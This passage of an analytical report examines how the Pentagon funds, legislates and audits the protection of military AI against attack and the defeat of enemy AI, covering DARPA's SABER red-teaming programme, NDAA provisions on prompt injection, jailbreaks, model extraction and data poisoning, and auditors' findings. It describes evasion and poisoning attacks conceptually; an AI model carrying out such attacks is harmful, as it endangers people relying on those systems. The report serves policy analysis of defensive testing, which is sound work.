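Buying equipment costs far more than inventing it, so it is fairer to compare SABER with other research spending. The Pentagon requested $2.2 billion for AI research in fiscal 2027, about 500 times SABER's yearly contract value. The narrow fielding total is 3,200 times that value. Labelling could still account for most of the remaining difference, since some of the $2.2 billion may go towards making AI resist attack.

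GARD allows a better comparison because DARPA funded both GARD and the AI work it is compared with. DefenseScoop reports that DARPA had put more than $2 billion into AI for national security since 2018 through a campaign called AI Next, which averages roughly $330 million a year over about six years. GARD's $10 million for fiscal 2024 was about 3 per cent of that yearly average.

The 3 per cent figure is probably a little low. Fiscal 2024 was GARD's last year, so its spending may have been falling, and other projects in the campaign may have dealt with robustness. The fiscal 2025 request, which had no money for GARD, included a further $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative to develop trustworthy AI. That aim clearly included reliability in ordinary use and may have included resistance to attack. A few per cent is still the best-supported estimate of how much of DARPA's AI research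 money went to hardening, though it comes from a single agency and was out of date by the time the fielding budget began to rise sharply.

### Money that the labels may hide

Classified research is the first reason to think these ratios may exaggerate the gap. The Department of War requested $58.7 billion for it in fiscal 2027, up from $37.2 billion the year before. One per cent of that would be $587 million, well over a hundred times SABER's yearly contracts, so even a modest secret effort would overturn the narrow count. But matching the narrow fielding total would take 23 per cent of the classified request, which is hard to believe when the same money presumably has to cover aircraft, satellites and much else.

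DARPA's answer to SABER bidders suggests that such work exists. The agency told them that techniques classified above Secret were outside the programme, but that they should mention any experience with such techniques. It evidently expected some bidders to have worked on attacks too sensitive for SABER. The answer does not show how many such attacks exist or how well they work.

Secrecy probably hides more of the work on defeating enemy AI than of the work on hardening one's own. An army that reveals how it can deceive an enemy's model gives the enemy time to retrain it. Hardening requirements have to reach many programme offices and contractors, so they are difficult to keep secret, even if the test results are classified. Secrecy also doesn't always cover the price, since the contract values for SABER, a Secret-level programme, are public.

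Electronic warfare budgets probably also include some counter-AI money. False signals that deceive sensors can also deceive any AI that interprets the sensor data. If a tenth of the Army's electronic warfare research funding for fiscal 2027 were for countering AI, that would be $30 million, about seven times the yearly value of SABER's contracts. The true share is unknown. Much of electronic warfare consists of jamming radios and radars, which an army would do whether or not its opponent used AI.

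A keyword search for AI and security would wrongly add some cyber projects to the counter-AI total. The DARPA cyber projects in HigherGov's summary, for example, include AI agents that defend networks.

The largest hidden sum may be the protection that contractors include in the price of their products. If programme offices spent 1 per cent of the narrow fielding total on hardening, that would come to $136 million, and the ratio would fall from 3,200:1 to about 97:1.

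Bastian's list of missing tools, procedures, ranges and guidelines is the best answer to this last possibility. A programme office that pays for hardening needs a way to check that it works. If such checks were as rare in March 2025 as he claimed, the Pentagon had to take much of its contractors' protection on trust, however much it had paid. His evidence is limited, since his slides claimed more than DARPA's web page did. It also has little bearing on efforts to defeat AI, because an intelligence agency could be very good at attacking foreign AI even if the Army had no means of testing its own.

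The proposed cut to the Pentagon's testing budget is a further concern. The Pentagon requested $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2027, a third of the $336.1 million it had for fiscal 2026. This account funds the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent testing office. When a bidder asked who might take over SABER's results, DARPA named DOT&E first, then US Cyber Command and an Army office that simulates enemy threats. SABER could take red-teaming to the fourth step of the maturity scale, a test under field conditions, but the fifth step needs a permanent team with its own funding. A two-thirds cut would leave DOT&E with less money for such a team.

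### Drones as a yardstick

The Pentagon must also split money between using drones and stopping an opponent's, so its drone budget offers a rough standard for judging the counter-AI ratio. The relevant counter-drone figures are $14.4 billion in the mandatory drone programme and $20.6 billion across the whole budget, the latter from the summary chapter of the Pentagon's budget overview.

Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s Counter-Drone Task Force Seeks More Than $580 Million For R&D* reports a much smaller figure, $580.3 million, which covers only the fiscal 2027 research request of the task force leading counter-drone work. The task force also requested an unknown amount for procurement.

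Within the drone programme, $39.2 billion goes to purposes other than counter-drone defence, 2.7 times the $14.4 billion for counter-drone defence. Across the whole budget, the Pentagon requested $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, 2.6 times the $20.6 billion for countering drones. If Congress does not approve the mandatory money, these two sums fall to $14.8 billion and $6.2 billion, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. The Pentagon was planning to spend between two and three dollars on drones for each dollar on stopping them. For AI, the lowest ratio in the table is 5 to 1, and it requires very generous assumptions.

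Research budgets show a similar difference. In fiscal 2026 the Army gained separate budget lines for applied research and advanced technology against small drones. These two lines and an existing one for prototypes received a total of $65.7 million that year. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $183.0 million for the two new lines and nothing for the prototype line. With the task force's request, the total for counter-drone research is about $763 million, nearly 180 times the yearly value of SABER's contracts.

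Spending on drones and counter-drone defence is an imperfect guide to what counter-AI should cost. Counter-drone defence needs sensors and weapons at every site it protects, and each interceptor works only once, whereas a red team can use the same software against many models. A force could therefore protect its AI well with a much lower ratio of protection spending to AI spending than drones require. But counter-drone defence also has an office with its own budget request and money to buy equipment in quantity, while the published funding for GARD and SABER covers only research.

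## What strategies, laws and offices give priority to

Leaders can partly make up for a small counter-AI budget by setting deadlines and putting someone in charge, neither of which costs much. Their orders and laws therefore help show whether they press for counter-AI as hard as they press for fielding military AI. These documents are evidence only of attention, since a requirement does not guarantee a capability. They may also be incomplete, because officials may leave out work they want to keep secret.

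Most of the American evidence comes from the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, and an AI strategy that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued on 9 January 2026.

### Seven lead projects

The Department of War (2026) set out its AI strategy in a memo from Hegseth to senior leaders, commanders and agency directors. He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force and named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" under the headings of warfighting, intelligence and enterprise (office work). The department's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* uses the same three headings.

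| Project | Purpose | Stated link to counter-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities | Possible |
| Agent Network | AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) help to plan campaigns and manage battles | None |
| Ender's Foundry | AI-enabled simulation helps forces stay ahead of opponents that use AI | Possible |
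| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours instead of years | None |
| Project Grant | Changing pressure on opponents replaces fixed forms of deterrence | None |
| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get commercial AI models, at all classification levels | None |
| Enterprise Agents | Offices get a method for building AI agents quickly and securely | Security mentioned, not explained |

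Swarm Forge comes closest to counter-AI. It includes fighting "against" AI-enabled capabilities, but Hegseth did not specify what that means. It could include deceiving the software in an enemy drone, or it could equally mean shooting the drone down, which isn't counter-AI. Ender's Foundry might also help, since troops could practise deceiving a simulated opponent.

No project in Hegseth's memo is mainly about protecting American AI from attack. He does not mention in it poisoned data, prompt injection, red teams or any other way of attacking a model or testing its defences.

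Hegseth also referred to classified annexes to the strategy, containing "special initiatives" that he wanted to speed up too. Work on defeating an opponent's AI would probably be in those annexes, so the public memo's list is better evidence about efforts to harden AI than about efforts to defeat it.

### Speed against caution

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. He probably meant something similar to what AI researchers mean by it, which is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend, though he could have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. On the first reading, he was accepting that a model might misbehave by itself. He did not discuss the separate risk of an opponent deliberately making it misbehave.

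Chris Manning, who oversees Army research, made a similar point about equipment in general. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "speed is more important than perfection" was a guiding principle of the Army's new prototype programme (*To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

Hegseth told CDAO to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He wanted updates to arrive "faster than the enemy can adapt". Such speed may improve security, because an attack designed for one model may fail against the next. But a new model can also have new weaknesses, and 30 days leaves little time to look for them. DARPA's SABER programme plans nine months for four experiments on a single type of vehicle. Testing a language model should be quicker because it needs no vehicle or outdoor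 range, but it has to be repeated for every release.

The strategy's measures of success also favour speed. CDAO has to track how quickly the lead projects deploy AI and how long their update cycles are. It also has to measure how much people use AI systems and how much the systems help missions, and future funding will depend mainly on those two measures. Nobody has to report how a system performs under attack. A project leader who spent two months on red-teaming would look slow in the monthly report and might get no credit for the result.

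Hegseth also wanted to eliminate "blockers". His list includes test and evaluation, certification, and authorisations to operate, the formal approvals a system needs before it can run on Pentagon networks. He could have meant either that tests were obstacles or that they faced obstacles. He set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

### What Congress required

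The board cannot waive statutes, so the security provisions that Congress had just passed in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) carry more weight than an ordinary internal rule. The two main ones are *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), on how the department secures its AI, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), on the security of AI it buys. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises these and several related sections.

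| Section | Requirement | Who must act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1507 | Keep certain cyber red teams that support operational testing, unless the secretary gives Congress a certification | Defence secretary | None |
| 1512 | Write and carry out a department-wide AI security policy | Defence secretary | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Review current AI security and report the gaps to Congress | Defence secretary | 31 August 2026 |
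| 1513 | Write a security framework for purchased AI and apply it to contractors | Defence secretary | None, but a status update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1515 | Add AI to cybersecurity training | Defence secretary, through the Chief Information Officer | 18 December 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up a team to write standards for assessing AI models, including their security | Defence secretary | June 2026 |

The last two deadlines come from U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) also requires the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other states.

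#### Threats the law names

Section 1512 requires the policy to cover seven threats, including prompt injection, model extraction, tampering and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions). Another is the serialisation attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in the file that stores a model. Section 1513 adds data poisoning.

Neither section names evasion, such as an opponent repainting its tanks to fool a drone. The list in section 1512 isn't exhaustive, and the section also calls for standards on resilience against "unauthorized manipulation", so the Pentagon could include evasion. As written, though, the lists fit office language models better than battlefield cameras, and an official could cover every named threat without testing whether a drone recognises a repainted tank.

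#### Rules for contractors

Section 1513 has more force over companies because it requires the Pentagon to change its procurement rules so that contractors must follow the new security practices. The strictest requirements are meant to resemble those for the government's national security systems. Besides the finished product, the section covers the model's parameters, its training data and the software that evaluates its trustworthiness.

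Congress also told the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the security benefits. It put this concern for speed in the security law before Hegseth made speed the theme of his strategy.

They wanted the framework to build on existing schemes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which covers defence contractors. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that scheme's second phase, which was due to begin on 10 November, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The suspension weakens one of the obvious means of enforcing section 1513, though it doesn't cancel the section.

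#### Agreement and deadlines

A February 2026 analysis in Lawfare found that the Pentagon and Congress largely agreed on AI cybersecurity. Hegseth had included secure use in his definition of responsible AI. But the assessment framework under section 1533 might focus less on safety than the law suggests, according to the analysis.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the June and August deadlines. Three weeks before 31 August, the Washington Examiner wrote that the department still owed Congress the report on AI security. Congress required the department to send the report to the armed services committees but did not require it to publish the report, so the committees could have it without the public knowing. The training deadline had not passed in early December.

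### What each side was given

| | Fielding, under the strategy | Protection, under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Named projects | Seven, plus at least three from each military department, combatant command and agency | None in these sections |
| Deadlines | Often 30 to 180 days, with first demonstrations within six months | About six months for a policy, eight for a report and twelve for training |
| Responsible official | One leader for each project, with CDAO tracking the whole effort | Mostly the defence secretary, who has to delegate |
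| Staff | An AI Integration Lead for each service and combatant command, and special powers over pay and hiring | One team to assess models, and some protection for existing cyber red teams |
| Progress checks | Monthly, to the deputy secretary | One report and one update to Congress |
| Power over deployment | A board that can waive requirements | No stated power to stop a system that fails an attack test |

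Some of this contrast comes from the type of document. A secretary can assign subordinates work for next month, while a law usually leaves such details to the department. A law is also harder to undo than the memo, which Hegseth's successor could cancel in a day.

The policy under section 1512 could fill several of the gaps. For example, it could make an attack test a condition for authorisation to operate. That would supply the rule needed for the sixth step of the maturity scale. However, the Barrier Removal Board might treat the detailed tests as requirements it can waive, because Congress required the department to have a policy but officials would write the tests.

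The department can exclude AI for other reasons. Section 1532 bars systems from DeepSeek and from several countries, including China and Russia, but allows case-by-case waivers. In 2026 the Pentagon also declared Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Senator Mark Kelly pointed out at the May hearing that the statute the Pentagon invoked covers the risk of an adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system.

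Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, defended the decision mainly on other grounds. He said Anthropic's terms prohibited uses such as battlefield management and weapons development, and that the company had come to seem an unreliable partner. Kelly objected that forces were still using Claude in operations against Iran, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a sabotage risk. Michael replied that the department had stopped all updates so that nobody could alter the software during a battle.

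Stopping updates protects against a harmful change by the supplier but also blocks fixes for newly discovered weaknesses. It is also hard to combine with a policy of deploying new models within 30 days. The dispute shows that the Pentagon can order a model's removal, at least when it distrusts the supplier. It is untested whether the Pentagon would do so because a red team found the model easy to deceive.

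### What the senators asked about

Senators at the May hearing on research priorities for fiscal 2027 did not ask aloud how well fielded AI resists attack, although the question would have fit the topic. The discussion of AI security was about Chinese companies "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Michael also warned about foreign nationals at AI companies. Distillation resembles model extraction, but the targets discussed were American laboratories, not military systems in use. Senators may have asked about battlefield attacks in a classified briefing on the AI race with China shortly before the hearing.

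Michael said that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million people had used GenAI.mil's tools, up from 80,000. The figure includes everyone who has ever tried them, not only regular users.

Counter-AI fared better in the research budgets discussed at the hearing than in the questions. Manning said that the Army was increasing research on long-range fires, counter-drone work and "counter-C5ISRT", which means work against an opponent's command, communications, computing, cyber, surveillance and targeting systems. Much of this is ordinary electronic warfare, but deceiving AI-assisted targeting would also count. The Army chose to rely more on commercial investment in autonomy, and the Air Force accepted some near-term risk in its research on autonomous AI. At least in research, then, the services were not putting all their extra money into fielding.

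The Navy's witness, Dave Tremper, said that a reconfigurable cybersecurity laboratory at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific topped the Navy's list of unfunded laboratory projects. A laboratory for electromagnetic and cyber countermeasures came second. Neither is specifically for AI, but both could support work on attacking or protecting it.

Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing, thought the department was probably lagging on policy. She asked whether its rules were keeping pace with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose requested budget had grown quickly. She said the main directive on autonomous weapons was not designed for how quickly AI-driven targeting is now being combined with autonomous munitions. Michael agreed that the directive "absolutely needs updating". Both were speaking about the governance of autonomous weapons in general, so the exchange is evidence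 that rules lag behind fielding, but not specifically that protection against attack does.

### Who answers for counter-AI

None of these public documents names one official responsible for counter-AI across the department. Michael comes closest. He told the senators that he now oversaw CDAO, DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Strategic Capabilities Office and the Test Resource Management Center. CDAO, which leads AI adoption, and DARPA, which runs SABER, therefore report to the same person.

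Michael oversees both DARPA and the people who field AI. That could help protection, because he can order those people to act on what a DARPA red team finds. It could also put protection at a disadvantage. He described his job as delivering battlefield-ready technology "at velocity and scale", and if a red team's findings delayed a system, he would have to choose between two parts of his own organisation. His six critical technology areas include applied AI but have no separate entry for counter-AI.

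Other officials and offices share the task. The Chief Information Officer works with CDAO on authorisations and must add AI to cybersecurity training. The department's policy office leads on the autonomous weapons directive. The National Security Agency is responsible for the guidance on theft and sabotage and for the AI security centre that Congress ordered a year earlier. The act formally assigns most other duties to Hegseth, who can delegate them without announcing it. Responsibility for defeating an opponent's AI is harder to trace, since it may well belong to intelligence agencies or cyber units that publish little.

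The split in responsibility for protecting AI may not reflect neglect, because the work involves procurement, networks, testing and intelligence, and no single office could do all of it. Counter-drone work has the same difficulty, but the Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 for it. Michael said the task force brings different technologies together so that companies see larger combined demand and produce more. Companies that sell protection for AI have no equally visible customer.

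### The bills for fiscal 2027

The House passed its version of the 2027 defence authorisation act on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206. The bill includes a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would cover AI in development and testing as well as in operation, so officials could record a weakness before an opponent used it. It would be broader than counter-AI because it would also cover ordinary faults.

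The same bill would also help the department field AI. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a "rapid deployment framework" to speed up the security approval and deployment of AI models on the department's shared platforms. Approvals could be both quicker and better if the framework provided standard tests and enough security staff, but if it mainly set shorter time limits, staff would have less chance to find problems.

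A section list from the House Armed Services Committee also includes a review and realignment of the department's cybersecurity duties. The Senate committee's bill would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also be Chief Information Officer and the secretary's principal cyber adviser, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. This official might be a natural choice to lead hardening. But the bill would also give fielding new institutions, by authorising a separate combatant command for autonomous systems and requiring a department-wide system for deploying AI agents.

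Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, is about companies that supply the Pentagon with frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. As introduced, it counts the theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) as an incident. This again concerns the supplier's security, not attacks on AI in the field.

None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed in July, and Legal 500 described the act's future as uncertain after the midterm elections. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it alongside defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The fiscal 2026 act therefore remained the main law on protecting military AI.

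### Britain and NATO

Britain's announced funding shows a similar difference. In November 2024 the government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research with initial public funding of about £8.2 million, and invited companies to contribute. In May 2025 it announced more than £1 billion, over 120 times as much, for the Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027, with AI helping to speed up targeting.

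This ratio has the same weaknesses as the American ones. The laboratory does research and has interests beyond the armed forces, while the web includes communications and other equipment that isn't AI. The £8.2 million was also only a first instalment. The laboratory's initial funding was slightly more than the value of the two SABER contracts, although Britain's defence budget is far smaller than that of the United States. This doesn't establish which country spends more overall, because DARPA and the American intelligence agencies have other programmes.

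NATO's members adopted a joint AI strategy in 2021, committing to test the safety, security and robustness of military AI, and revised it in 2024. In June 2025 they agreed on a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months. The time limit is easier for outsiders to check than the general promise to test, because people can disagree about how much testing is enough. NATO owns little of the equipment its members would use in a war, so most of that testing is up to national governments.

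## What auditors have found

Congress told the Pentagon to report the gaps in its AI security by 31 August 2026, but the public may never see the report. Published audits are the closest substitute. Several bear on the subject, but none measured how well military AI withstands attack. In 2018 auditors reviewed a related problem, the cybersecurity of weapons, and their findings give some idea of what they might find in a similar review of AI.

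### Who chooses the questions

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) often starts a review because lawmakers asked for one, as the Senate Armed Services Committee did for the 2018 weapons review. The Pentagon's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the department, can open an inquiry itself, and the law entitles it to access the people and records it thinks it needs.

Both bodies can only make recommendations, which Pentagon officials accept or dispute. The inspector general calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers have agreed on a remedy, even if they haven't yet carried it out, and "closed" only after checking that they have.

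Public audits can be less specific than the evidence behind them. GAO left the details of weapons' weaknesses out of its 2018 report and promised Congress a classified briefing. Its 2022 report on AI is the public version of a more sensitive one.

### Weapons that testers could take over

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on the results of cybersecurity tests on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017. Auditors also interviewed the National Security Agency, all the military test organisations and officials from nine weapons programmes. The nine programmes were not a representative sample, and the report was not about AI.

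Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had weaknesses that could stop it from doing its job. A two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several teams used free software or default passwords they had looked up online.

Operators often didn't notice test attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. Another rebooted a system to imitate an attack, but the operators didn't suspect one because the system often crashed. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test.

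These tests probably understated the problem, because most lasted between a few days and a few weeks and the teams generally imitated attackers of low or moderate skill. Many programme officials, including some whose systems nobody had tested, still told GAO that their systems were secure, citing the security controls they had installed.

Others complained that testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this because a real attacker would have far more time and money. The same argument will probably arise over white-box tests of AI.

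GAO made no recommendations in this first review, so there is no list of promised repairs to check.

### Passwords and server rooms

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) examined the department's progress in writing rules for AI and whether its offices protected AI data and technology from cyber threats. The auditors counted 446 AI projects and chose six to visit, four in the armed services and two at contractors. The six were not a statistical sample, so the results can't be projected onto the other 440.

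The auditors checked ordinary security. Two of the four service sites did not enforce strong passwords, two did not review their networks for unusual activity, and three had gaps in physical security. One contractor did not scan its network for vulnerabilities. The auditors worried mainly that someone would steal valuable technology. They did not try to deceive a model or check whether anyone had tampered with its training data.

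Some of the explanations auditors heard overlooked the risk of data poisoning. An Air Force official defended the lack of stricter login controls by saying the project used publicly available data. That makes sense if secrecy is the only concern, but an opponent can poison a model by changing its data. A Marine Corps analyst saw no threat because his system was not connected to the internet and he trusted his colleagues, but isolation is little help if the data were corrupted before they reached the system.

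Counter-AI came up only in a comment from the director of the Army's AI task force. He told the auditors that AI systems were vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and that hackers might work out a model's weaknesses and parts of its original data. He wanted protections designed for these problems, which do not arise in ordinary computer systems. He also proposed adding "counter AI" to an Army security regulation, but there he used the term in yet another sense, to mean protecting the data that Army units accidentally release to an opponent's AI.

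The DoD Office of Inspector General replied that the security classification guide it had already recommended should address his concerns. Such a guide specifies what staff must keep secret, which could make a model harder to attack because attackers do worse when they know less about their target. It would not show whether a repainted tank could fool the model, and the auditors did not recommend any test that would.

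The audit produced 34 recommendations, counting the same advice to different services separately. When the report was published, three were closed, 23 were resolved and eight were still in dispute or unanswered. In October 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General still listed three as open, covering passwords and multifactor login, network monitoring, and the security of data centres and server racks. The list names all four services together, so it's unclear how many still had work to do. Five years is a long time for these fixes, though some of the delay may have been in sending the auditors proof that they were done.

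### Contracts, inventories and job descriptions

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) followed up the first weapons review by examining guidance and documents from five programmes. Programmes had run or planned more cyber tests during development than their predecessors. But the contracts for three of the five contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, even though the department's own guidance warned, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it".

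GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps explain to programmes how to write and verify such requirements. The Army issued guidance in March 2022. The Navy expects to finish its instruction by the end of fiscal 2028, seven and a half years after GAO made the recommendation. That instruction would also address the recommendation to the Marine Corps.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covered the Pentagon's management of AI. The auditors reviewed nine AI strategies and plans, surveyed the department and interviewed officials. They found that the strategies did not fully describe the resources AI would need or the risks of adopting it, and that the department's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. The Pentagon agreed with all seven recommendations, and GAO has closed six.

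The seventh calls for guidance on which parts of the department are responsible for what in AI. In August 2026, officials told GAO they expected to finish the guidance by April 2027. The delay may help explain why it is hard to find one official who is responsible for counter-AI.

Because the inventory is incomplete, nobody can work out what share of military AI has been tested against attacks. In 2020 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that officials disagreed about what to count as AI. A technical manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory called one missile project AI, while the project's manager said it was autonomy that followed preset flight formations.

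In 2023, GAO reported that the Pentagon lacked department-wide guidance for buying AI and had not fully defined its AI workforce. Without a full definition, the department can't easily tell how many of its people could attack or protect an AI model.

A November 2024 evaluation of CDAO's AI policymaking and purchasing, by the DoD Office of Inspector General, found that CDAO was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan to implement its AI strategy. Yet GAO closed some of its 2022 recommendations partly because CDAO had shared implementation guidance in March 2024. Both auditors can be right if the guidance and the plan are different documents, but a closed recommendation may show only that officials produced a document.

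### The audits of 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Four were Pentagon purchases, which the auditors chose from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. The list has fewer than half as many entries as the 446 projects counted in 2019, but the difference surely reflects a new way of counting, not a decline in military AI. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved.

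GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, because agency policy did not require it. The lessons GAO meant include contract terms on testing, so if one Pentagon office worked out how to write an attack test into an AI contract, other offices might never hear of it. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed. The auditors' method could not have shown how any of the 13 systems would perform under attack.

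In February 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General completed an evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was integrating Maven, the AI programme that began by identifying objects in video and images. This work is harder to judge because the office lists the report as classified, with no redacted version.

In June the DoW Office of Inspector General began reviewing open recommendations from five earlier reports, as it announced in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The five are the Maven and CDAO evaluations, a classified report on language technology, and two reports on quantum technologies. The review does not cover the 2020 audit of AI data.

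### What nobody asked in public

The findings fall into three groups, according to how directly they bear on counter-AI.

| Bearing on counter-AI | Audit | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against attack | GAO, 2018 | Testers found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons they tested |
| Protection against attack | DoD Office of Inspector General, 2020 | Sites with AI projects had weak passwords, monitoring and physical security |
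| Protection against attack | GAO, 2021 | Three of five weapons programmes had contracts with no cyber requirements at award |
| General management | GAO, 2022 | AI strategies were incomplete and responsibilities unclear |
| General management | DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024 | CDAO was late with its policy and plan |
| Only implies a gap | GAO, 2022 | The AI inventory was incomplete, so nobody could calculate the share of systems tested |
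| Only implies a gap | GAO, 2026 | Offices did not pass on lessons, including those about testing |

None of these audits directly assessed how ready the Pentagon is to withstand attacks on its AI or to defeat an opponent's. The findings on protection concern ordinary computer security, but they are relevant to protecting AI because an intruder with a stolen password might alter training data or copy a model.

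The absence of such an audit is weak evidence that the people who commission audits have given the subject low priority. For GAO's 2022 and 2026 reports, lawmakers asked about plans, resources and purchasing. The absence is not evidence that military AI is badly protected. It also doesn't prove that no auditor has looked, because the Maven evaluation may have covered attacks on the software. Work on defeating foreign AI would be even less likely to appear in a public audit.

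Public audits are possible despite secrecy. In 2018, GAO described weaknesses in weapons without naming the systems. The Agriculture Department's inspector general has audited the security controls on the department's AI and found that officials had put implementation ahead of security, according to MeriTalk. The department's systems are less sensitive than the Pentagon's, but nobody has publicly answered a similar question for the armed forces.

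### How far the weapons review is a precedent

The history of weapons cybersecurity shows that a known danger can go largely unaddressed for over 20 years. The National Research Council warned about the growing reliance on connected computers in 1991, and in 1996 GAO reported that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems. Yet experts and officials told GAO that weapons programmes paid little attention to cybersecurity until around 2014. Some programme offices tried to avoid cyber tests, arguing that there was nothing to assess because their weapons had no cyber requirements.

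The department changed course from 2014, issuing or revising at least 15 policies and guidance documents, and the Navy, Air Force and Army each set up an office or task force for the problem. Congress ordered an evaluation of every weapon system's cyber weaknesses by the end of 2019. Most of these steps came before GAO published its review, so the review can't have prompted them. The weapons in the tests mostly dated from before the reforms, so the review showed the results of the earlier neglect.

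Staffing and secrecy limited what the reforms could do. Test officials said their staff left for much better-paid jobs at private companies once they had gained experience. Classification rules also stopped the officials who assessed weapons from telling other programmes about specific weaknesses, so designers could repeat mistakes already found elsewhere. Both problems could easily affect AI, where private companies also compete for specialists and an opponent would gain a lot from knowing which inputs fool a model.

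AI could make these problems worse. Many of the weaknesses in the 2018 review had standard remedies, such as changing a default password or encrypting a connection. Evasion attacks have no equally dependable remedy, as the many broken defences in the research literature suggest. They may also be harder to notice. In several weapons tests, the intruders left traces in system logs that operators could have read, but a drone that mistakes a tank for a lorry may record only the wrong classification, with high confidence.

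Officials on one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days, although fully testing a patch could take months. Such delays may be less of a problem for AI. Replacing a model on a server is much easier than updating a ship at sea, so the owners of office AI could fix a known weakness quickly.

The Pentagon also has some advantages it lacked in the 1990s. It has cyber test teams and rules that apply to weapons, and the fiscal 2026 defence act names several kinds of attack on AI. Officials could build on these by extending the existing tests to the model itself.

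Auditors of battlefield AI might find very few Pentagon test results to examine. GAO had years of test reports to read for its weapons review because teams had repeatedly broken into weapons and recorded how they did it. But DARPA was still describing a "limited ability" to carry out such tests on battlefield AI when it launched SABER.

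## What the testing offices report

The people who test a military system are well placed to learn whether an opponent could fool it. The Pentagon divides this work among several offices. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, the armed services' agencies carry out operational tests, and DOT&E approves the test plans for the systems it oversees and judges the results. DOT&E's annual reports to Congress for fiscal 2024 and 2025 contain little about attacks on AI, perhaps partly because ordinary testing is poorly suited to the problem.

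### Why ordinary tests suit AI badly

Testers can't try a system in every condition it will meet, so they test it in a range of conditions and estimate how it will perform in the rest. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends design of experiments, a method of this kind, because it gets the most information from limited resources.

A drone that has to recognise enemy armour will meet scenes that differ in distance, angle, light, paint and other features. If ten such features can each take five values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Testers cannot try them all, but they can estimate typical performance from a random sample. If the drone gets 300 randomly chosen combinations right, they can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. A drone that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting all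 300 right.

An opponent has no reason to choose at random. A failure rate of 1 per cent would still leave about 98,000 combinations that fool the drone, and the opponent needs only one that it can reproduce on its own tanks. The testers estimate the average error, E[error(*x*)], over the scenes *x* that they expect, while the opponent looks for the maximum, max error(*x*), over the scenes it can create. The average can be close to zero even when the maximum is one, which means certain failure. The opponent might also use a paint pattern that wasn't among the five values, so the drone could still be fooled even if it had a perfect score on all 9.8 million combinations.

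AI models' sensitivity to small changes in input makes the estimate less reliable. With most equipment, testers can assume that if it works at 1,000 and 1,200 metres, it also works at 1,100. An AI model may give a different answer to a nearly identical image. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this sensitivity among several reasons why comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Another is that models can have hundreds of millions of parameters, most with no meaning that a tester could check. The guidebook exempts older AI that follows rules written by people, which testers can treat as ordinary software.

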